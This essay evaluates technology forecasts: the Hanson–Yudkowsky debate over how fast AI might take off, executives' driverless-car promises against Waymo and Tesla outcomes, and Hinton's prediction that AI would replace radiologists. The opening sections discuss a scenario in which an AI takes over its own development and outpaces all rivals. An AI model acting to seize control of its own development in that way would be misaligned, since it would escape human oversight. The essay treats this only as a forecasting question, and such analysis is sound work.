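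Those objections are sound if the claim is about AIs exchanging thoughts directly. For takeoff, however, it matters more whether a leader's gains leak to its rivals, which can happen in other ways. One reader noted that by 2023 hobbyists were already training small models on text that GPT-4 had produced, which transferred some of its abilities without access to its internals. This is closer to Hanson's picture, in which information leaks between projects, than to one in which every project keeps what it has learned to itself.

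Algorithms have spread even more readily. An improvement to the transformer would help anyone's system, whether it handles speech, text or images. Yudkowsky had expected changes to one system's code to be of little use to another, though by 2011 he acknowledged that chess programmers had borrowed each other's techniques. One commenter argued that he had been talking about an AI modifying its own mind, which is different from human researchers sharing papers. That may be what he meant, but he supported his claim by citing the incompatible AI designs of the time, and those designs have since converged.

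The compute claim is probably the most important for takeoff. Histories of deep learning often start with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in leading training runs doubled roughly every six months, and most of the improvement in AI depended on that growth. This would have been very surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008.

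Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the algorithms were missing too. One argued that researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way on the hardware they had if they'd been given the right papers, but would still have had to invent the transformer if they'd been given only modern chips. Another pointed out that a trained model needs far less computing power to run than to train, and that by 2023 a fairly capable one ran on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that this laptop model was much worse than the best ones and could not learn in any lasting way, so it hardly supports the idea that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind.

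Yudkowsky says researchers have needed so much hardware because they aren't clever enough to do without it. This may be true, and nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run a human-level mind. But it doesn't justify his forecast that a small team would find such a program, since the team would have consisted of the same sort of researchers.

The last claim in the table is harder to judge. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players in 2017 without studying their games, as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson thought it very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to do well without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II first learned from records of human play, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Language models seem the better test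 because they are far more general than any Go program, and they favour Hanson. 1a3orn gave him only a fraction of a point because neither man had made a clear enough prediction. A system might learn from people first and then go well beyond them through practice, in which case each man would be right about a different stage.

Hanson's lead of four to two in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six grades are not independent. He does well on sharing, algorithms and compute largely because one approach, large neural networks, worked and everybody adopted it. If a compact, secret program had worked instead, he might have lost all three.

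### What the graders concluded

1a3orn judged that Hanson did "a little better", on a small sample. Someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw, and others might reasonably think that Hanson did much better. 1a3orn also advised relying on ideas with some record of successful prediction, as Hanson did when he drew on economics, including the tendency of new technologies to converge. Yudkowsky reasoned from his own reading of evolution and brain size, which led him to predict poorly about compute. The advice is sensible, but a handful of related predictions by two people can't do much to confirm it, and Hanson's approach did not stop him from being overconfident in Cyc.

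Other readers thought that Yudkowsky did better overall. They believed his main mistake was to dismiss simple, scaled-up neural networks, and that the rest of his case could stand without that claim. They thought Hanson's case was harder to repair because he had expected intelligence to need separate engineering for many different skills. Christiano assessed the mechanism similarly but sided with Hanson on concentration.

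Garfinkel was much more critical of Yudkowsky, though he warned that his examples were "cherry-picked" and that a full survey would surely give a more positive impression. He considered the selection fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel also gave about a 50% chance that he would need to correct something.

Garfinkel's criticism of the argument itself does not depend on which examples he chose. He thought a claim as extreme as Yudkowsky's needed very strong reasons, and that the size of the genome and the gap between humans and chimpanzees were nowhere near enough. Readers can check that without knowing about Yudkowsky's other predictions.

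The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who opens up a new subject. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said he would correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general views a lot of weight. Others added that many researchers had since moved towards Yudkowsky's concern about AI. Garfinkel answered with the analogy of someone who, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but to a figure still much closer to zero than to 50%. The early warning might have contained a valuable insight without being well calibrated. Similarly, Yudkowsky's work is a good reason to consider a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but his record is little help in estimating how likely one is.

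Yudkowsky has claimed that he came off better than Hanson. He wrote in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than he had argued in the debate, and that the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own position had been. He said that Hanson's view did not allow for a system like GPT-3, a 2020 language model that did many different tasks with a fairly simple design.

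GPT-3 surprised Yudkowsky, but it may still count in his favour if it would have surprised Hanson more. It is hard to establish what either man would have predicted. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that humans have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, which suggested that one general design could do many things. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did clearly predict that human-level AI would work across many fields, but that is different from predicting that a simple design would achieve this. Even if he gets full credit for generality, GPT-3 came from a company with a great deal of hardware, so it doesn't support the basement scenario.

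Comparing only Hanson and Yudkowsky also leaves out people who rejected the views they shared. In a 2013 Econlib post, an economist agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably come this century and matter enormously. Events since then have favoured their view over the economist's doubts.

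### Why the central claim has not come due

Yudkowsky forecast a sudden jump after an AI reached a critical level of ability, not at a particular date. In 2021 he said he was confident about an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and increasingly unsure about AIs further below that level. As of October 2026, no AI has taken over its own development and left every rival behind within weeks. But his forecast requires this only after an AI has passed the critical level, and he never gave a test for whether one has.

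Events since 2008 have made Yudkowsky's original scenario less likely. He described a small team with little hardware, whose AI would have little effect on the world before the jump. The most capable systems have instead come from companies with huge amounts of computing power, and millions of people were using them long before anything like a takeoff. A sudden jump could still happen inside one of those companies, because they already own vast data centres that could run a better algorithm. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky allowed for a large agency with huge amounts of hardware, although he did not expect one.

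Christiano has pressed Yudkowsky on what he expects in the meantime, offering to bet on almost any measurable trend because he thought two such different views of AI ought to lead to different predictions about something sooner. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would extrapolate straight lines in the near term, and that his own story looks like business as usual until the world "starts to end sharply". If so, steady progress up to the critical point is about equally likely on both views, so it should do little to favor either one.

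## Driverless cars

Yudkowsky gave no date for the sudden jump he predicted, so nobody can yet call it late. Companies that promised driverless cars did give dates, and nearly all have passed. The cars did arrive, but years late and in far smaller numbers than promised.

### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, with Stanford's in first place. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base, where cars had to drive about 60 miles in traffic while merging, parking and obeying traffic law. Six of the eleven starters finished.

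The 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a car had to work for only one day, so extrapolating from these three races would have made driverless taxis seem closer than they were. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started a driverless-car project in 2009. The project later became Waymo, a separate company with the same parent company as Google.

### What the companies promised

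| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people would use driverless cars | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford launched no such service, and its partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
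| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | In 2021 almost every Lyft ride still had a human driver |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM closed the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day | About 4,000 vehicles and half a million trips a week in late 2026 |
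| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | Service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, and the fleet passed 1,300 in late 2026 |

Brin's forecast was off by about three years, which isn't bad for a new technology. The forecasts of large fleets were much less accurate. Waymo's plan implied that each car would make 50 trips a day, but its cars make about 18. Six years after Musk's deadline, Tesla had less than 1/700 of the million robotaxis he forecast.

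The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list of forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts 20, 18 of which had come due, and says that none had come true. His definition of driverless is strict, but Ford and Musk would have missed their dates under a looser one too.

### Brooks's own dates

Brooks had led robotics research at MIT and founded a company that sold robots to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. He was reacting to what he later recalled as immense hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

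Most of his dates are the earliest he thought something could happen. He thought a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours could start in one major US city no earlier than 2021. His earliest date for ten such cities was 2025, and for 50 of the 100 biggest it was 2028. He did not expect a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area, even a restricted one, before 2032.

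The first three dates have been far more accurate than the companies' forecasts. Waymo expanded past ten cities during 2026 and is very unlikely to reach 50 before 2028. The 2032 date looks clearly wrong. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", by his count eight years early. But he doesn't concede that the prediction was wrong, because people help the cars remotely.

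Brooks's format also makes his forecasts hard to get wrong. A "no earlier than" date fails only if the event happens sooner, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside everything would have a nearly perfect but useless record. Brooks took more risk than that, since his first date was only three years away. He also admits errors that the format would not count. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was only 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, and he says he was far too optimistic.

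Brooks lists other things he didn't see coming. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He calls that growth rate, 38% a year, very surprising. He predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on published research, but he didn't foresee that it would be language models.

Brooks had been right to doubt the forecasts of 2017, but some of his judgements after the technology had started to work were too pessimistic. His scorecard of January 2024 came soon after authorities had ordered some robotaxis off the streets. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), which covered the scorecard, reports his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". But Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May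 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In January 2026 Brooks thought Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla's version, the Cybercab, joined its public service in Austin that September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

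### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

When Brooks made his predictions, people generally took "self-driving" to mean what engineers call level 4, where the car never needs a human to take over within a set area and in suitable weather. Waymo's cars do their own steering and braking but can ask a person for advice, for instance to confirm that a traffic light is out. Brooks argues that this is less than the companies promised, and that paying for the help reduces the savings from having no driver.

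Brooks repeats a belief that the cars get help every few miles. In calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering" and cited Californian reports for 2024, in which Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox about 28,000. But a disengagement means that the car or a test driver switched off the automated driving, which needn't happen when a car asks for advice, so these figures don't measure how often the cars get help.

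Later data from California's utilities regulator support neither figure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote help in 33.3 million miles during the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and four per 100 rides. The count may exclude advice given to moving cars.

The service gives about 44,000 rides a day, and its cars stop and need remote help roughly 1,760 times. Even if each stop took 20 minutes to resolve, 25 people working at any given time could handle them, provided the requests arrived evenly. It therefore seems fair to call the cars driverless and to treat remote help as one of their running costs.

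The requests don't always arrive evenly. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars met dark traffic lights all over the city at once and asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarizing a Fast Company investigation, says cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. One stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Human drivers would also have handled the outage badly, but their mistakes would have varied, whereas the Waymos all had the same weakness.

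### The position in late 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it is in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than a year earlier, although Hubbard finds that the weekly rate was only about 8% above its April peak.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company compares its cars with human drivers over 270 million miles to June 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, though the rate in Austin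 was higher than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The data are weaker evidence about deaths, because at roughly one death per 100 million miles, a typical US figure, human drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's 270 million miles.

Waymo has done less well on freeways. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its cars for a software update and resumed freeway rides in July (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). In early November three more cars entered a closed construction zone, and another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways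 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

Tesla's robotaxi service is growing quickly from a small base. Its cars have passed 10 million autonomous miles, but the company did not say how many of those miles had a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). According to Tesla's own safety report, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), they drove 3.1 million miles without a supervisor between January and October 2026, with no injuries. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is right, cars no safer than human drivers would have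 had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of avoiding any injury crash. However, Tesla supplied both the count and the estimate, and in 2025 its taxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles with human monitors on board.

### From 99% to 99.9999%

A driverless taxi has to be extremely reliable to match human drivers. According to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, American drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

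Reliability here means the share of miles a car drives without a mistake that would cause a crash. The table compares a 60-mile demonstration, about the length of the 2007 race, with a fleet that drives 360,000 miles a day, as Waymo's did in California in the third quarter of 2026.

| Reliability per mile | Chance of a flawless demonstration | Crashes per day across the fleet | Flawless miles needed as proof |
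|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 3,600 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 360 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 36 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 99.94% | 3.6 | 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 99.994% | 0.36 | 3,000,000 |

A car that is 99% reliable is more likely than not to impress everyone at a demonstration, but a fleet of such cars would crash 3,600 times a day. Among cars at 99.9% or above, it is hard to tell from a demonstration which is more reliable.

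The last column is calculated from the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* miles, which is about e^(−*rn*) if mistakes occur at a rate of *r* per mile. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is 3/*r*, so 3/*r* miles without a mistake give reasonable confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r*. A hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need less than an hour to establish 99% reliability and 300 days to establish 99.9999%. Engineers would have to repeat at least some of the test after a major change to the software.

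Getting from 99% to 99.9999% means making 10,000 times fewer mistakes. A team that halves its mistakes every year would need a little over 13 years. Starting from the 2007 race, it would finish around 2021, close to when driverless taxis opened to the public. The match is partly luck, since annual halving is only an assumption. The example shows how steady exponential progress can look like early success followed by long disappointment and then a sudden arrival.

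Annual halving may also be hard to sustain, because engineers tend to fix the common mistakes first. The hundred test cars would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation only about every 100 days, and there are a great many such situations. Waymo's cars have had trouble with dark traffic lights and construction zones, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that they have also driven past stopped school buses and into flooded streets. Brooks once had to stand in front of a Waymo three times outside his house before it stopped trying to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out.

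More training data helps driverless cars, but it isn't the only factor. Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of training data because some situations are so rare. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) notes that Waymo had a better safety record than Tesla with a small fraction of Tesla's data. Waymo also used laser sensors and detailed maps in a restricted area, which made the problem easier.

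### Rules, costs and maps

When a car has no driver, the company has to answer for the car's mistakes. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let police cite the company for a car's traffic violations and let the state restrict a whole fleet. A fleet-wide restriction makes more sense than a similar restriction on human drivers would, because one program drives every car, but it also means that a few incidents can close a large part of the service. Cruise lost its whole service. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Brooks says the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and later closed it.

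But regulation can't explain most of the original delay. Texas has relatively few restrictions, and Tesla still kept a monitor in its Austin taxis throughout 2025. It probably wouldn't have paid for the monitors if it had trusted the cars without them.

Cost has slowed growth since then. Waymo has mostly used the Jaguar I-Pace, which sells for at least $57,000, and it also pays for remote staff and for people who retrieve or clean cars. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a Waymo door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo is not yet profitable. Tesla is trying to cut vehicle costs and now offers the Cybercab to some private buyers for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription.

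Each new city takes work too. Waymo's German launch begins with mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo has become quicker at this with practice. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Waymo had promised to go from five US cities to ten that year, and it reached 15. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The service still covers only separate areas, though, and a car that drives well in Phoenix can't simply start work in any other city.

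### Software that can go out at once

Most of these obstacles are much smaller for a language model. A company can release it to millions of people on the same day without building vehicles or mapping where they live. Many of its mistakes also do little harm. If a coding assistant writes a function that fails its tests, the programmer can discard it and ask again, so an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time, or even half the time, may be well worth using. Brooks himself thinks coding assistants have made real progress, though he calls the field narrow.

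The lesson from cars applies more strongly when software acts without anyone checking it and its mistakes are hard to undo. Reading medical scans has some of the same difficulty, because a missed tumour can kill. Long tasks can have it too, since a program that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. But a program can often detect and undo a mistake, which a car can't do after a collision.

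The gap of roughly ten years between the companies' promises and today's modest fleets is a reasonable warning for forecasts about AI in surgery or air traffic control. It is much weaker evidence about how soon AI could speed up AI research, where a company can use its own software the day it works, run many attempts and keep only the results that pass its tests. Adding the same delay to every AI forecast would therefore be a mistake.

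## The forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, looked easier to replace than drivers. Their scans are already digital, and a program can learn from millions of old scans with known diagnoses. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said "people should stop training radiologists now".

Hinton's reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". (Deep learning means training large neural networks on many examples.) The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* slightly paraphrases his remarks and includes two parts that people often leave out. He expected the software to outperform doctors because it could get far more experience, and he conceded that "it might be ten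 years but we got plenty of radiologists already". The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in November 2026.

### The prediction and the advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. Hinton predicted that AI would take over the diagnostic task, a question within his expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on hospitals, patients and the law. His advice to stop would follow from the prediction only if radiologists did little besides read scans, hospitals let the software work alone, and the number of scans didn't grow much.

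The advice was also risky, because American doctors need at least five years after medical school to become radiologists. If the country had stopped training them in 2016 and resumed in 2021, it would have had almost no new ones until 2026.

Hinton now remembers his prediction as bolder than it was. In a June interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled saying that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. Software can be better than people at a task long before people stop doing it, so the original prediction and the one he remembers should be judged separately.

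### How accurate the software became

Hinton's forecast proved right almost immediately on one narrow test. The researcher Deena Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Results like this had misled people before. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). It had done well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

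Newer software has passed a much harder test, the Swedish trial MASAI. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, with no significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

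Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse by this measure, but not whether it is better.

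Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than ordinary screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years among the people screened with AI. Many of the other extra detections may have been slow-growing cancers that would have appeared later or not at all.

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, with an average of 1.15 readings per woman. Nearly all the labour saved therefore came from cutting second readings, and Sweden could save little more unless some women's mammograms went unread by any doctor. Most American mammograms already have only one reader.

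### Doctors working with AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lung at one American hospital system. The AI checked each scan and moved those with suspected clots to the top of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists could overrule the AI in their daily work, but they agreed with it 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one.

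Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the study compares results before and after the AI arrived and doesn't yet isolate its effect.

Some earlier experiments give reason to worry about careless checking. Mousa describes one from 2004 in which breast specialists using computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while specialists without prompts found 68% on the same films. The gap was widest for cancers the computer had missed. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. Some improved with AI and others got worse, and neither experience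 nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit. Inaccurate AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

Hinton's forecast about accuracy was therefore right for some kinds of scan and unproven for most. He never said which scans he meant or how to measure "better", so a more exact grade isn't possible.

### Jobs, pay and scans

Many AI tools for radiology are already available. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update. RT Medical counts 1,164 radiology devices at the end of March, about three quarters of the total at the time. But being on the list is little evidence that a device benefits patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of the radiology tools have a registered trial.

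The number of radiologists has grown as well. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had about 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The clinic was using more than 250 AI models by then, according to The Decoder. Across the United States, radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, which was 48% above the 2015 level according to Mousa, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists were "still in demand" in late 2026. The article's headline shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco area is of technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than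 radiologists.

Scanning has also increased, at least in the places researchers and doctors have described. The hospital system in the blood-clot study did 16% more scans for clots after introducing AI. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the head of a Spanish radiology department says his field's workload has risen greatly and demand for radiologists has grown even faster than their number.

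Hinton's advice was plainly wrong for 2016, but it is harder to explain why software that can match doctors at some tasks has replaced so few of them.

### Why the software did not replace them

Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image. A program that detects blood clots in the lung won't necessarily detect a tumour in the same scan, so a radiologist still has to read the whole scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans, according to Mousa.

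A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it is used at a new hospital. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers often train their models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients before relying on it, even if the model worked well elsewhere.

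Imaging AI may not stay narrow. In September 2026 *Science* published a paper on a Chinese model that 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls the world's first expert-level general-purpose imaging AI. That is a press description, and hospitals elsewhere would still have to check the model's performance. The FDA's September list probably understates what the best systems can do, because the agency had apparently not authorised any generative AI device by June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

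Even a good model needs approval to read scans without a doctor, and the FDA sets a much higher standard for software that does so, since one defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Malpractice insurers have the same worry, and many cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed. Without that coverage, a hospital can hardly afford to let software sign its reports. Companies have often had to apply for approval again after retraining a model, although a 2022 law lets them get some planned changes approved in advance.

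These obstacles can sometimes be overcome. IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, works without a physician. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage. It rejects poor images and refers those patients to a specialist. Its maker agrees to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes if the clinics followed the rules. Other companies could do the same for equally narrow tasks.

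### Automating a task and replacing an occupation

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and more than that on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work combined. The number of radiologists a country needs therefore depends on how much of the job AI takes over and how many more scans people want.

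Let *s* be the share of a radiologist's time that goes on reading, *a* the share of that reading that AI takes over, and *D* the number of scans compared with today. If the other work grows in line with the scans, then

radiologists needed = *D* × (1 − *s* × *a*)

where 1 means today's number. Employment stays level if *D* is 1/(1 − *sa*). The table shows how much scanning would have to grow.

| Share of time spent reading | If AI does half the reading | If AI does all the reading |
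|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 900% |

Growth of 56% has a precedent. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call demand elastic when it rises a lot when price falls or, as here, when waiting time falls.

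Hinton had pictured radiology as a job that consists almost entirely of reading scans, and no plausible growth in scanning would save such a job. He told Big Technology that he was thinking of a former student who had become a radiologist because he didn't much like people. "All he did was interpret scans", Hinton said. Some radiologists do work this way. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and rarely speak to patients, so the 36% figure from three hospitals may be far too low for them.

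Elastic demand probably explains less of the past decade than Hinton and Mousa suggest. Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of radiologists were using AI in 2024, and the radiologists in the blood-clot study each read about ten of those scans a month. AI can't have made reading much cheaper while handling so little of it. An ageing population and better scanners would have increased demand anyway. AI also sometimes adds to the work. A Spanish radiologist told Xataka that it often mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour on a chest X-ray, which can lead to more tests.

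This also weakens Gans's argument that radiologists' continued employment should make everyone more confident that AI won't displace human workers. People have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, since AI seemed likely to take their jobs first, and Gans writes that the canary is "well and truly alive". But hardly any radiologists have yet worked alongside software that is able and allowed to read most scans alone, so their continued employment is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

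### Early or wrong?

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In the 2026 interview he agreed that he had been "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists advise on a few tricky cases and do the rest of their job. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

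Some hospital executives think regulation is now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. In 2026, the head of New York City's public hospitals said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). His hospitals would save a lot of money if he were right, and his example was breast cancer, where the evidence is unusually good.

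Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* also quotes a narrower claim by another executive on the same panel, who said that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans from low-risk patients. Taken literally, this isn't impressive, because a program that labeled every scan negative would get 100% of those scans right. Hospitals also need to know how often the AI labels a scan negative when the patient is ill.

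There is a strong case that Hinton was right but early about AI reading scans. Software keeps improving, and MASAI has shown that one radiologist with AI can often do the work of two. The case is much weaker for his advice, which depended on the timing. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton has said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would move his five-year date to 2031. Even if AI takes over the reading that year, doctors who ignored him and began training in 2016 will have had about ten years of well-paid work.

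## Go and the Mathematical Olympiad as tests of gradual progress

AI succeeded at the board game Go and at competition mathematics sooner than many experts expected, whereas Hinton and the carmakers had expected AI to succeed sooner than it did. Yudkowsky thinks the Go result shows that AI can improve in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, who has replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, thinks it shows much less. They argued about this online in September 2021, and in November they found one near-term question on which their probabilities differed, namely whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

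### Christiano's argument

Under the growth test in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice. Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that a worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that an AI somewhat worse than AGI would have almost as big an impact. If both claims are true, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time anyone builds an extremely powerful one.

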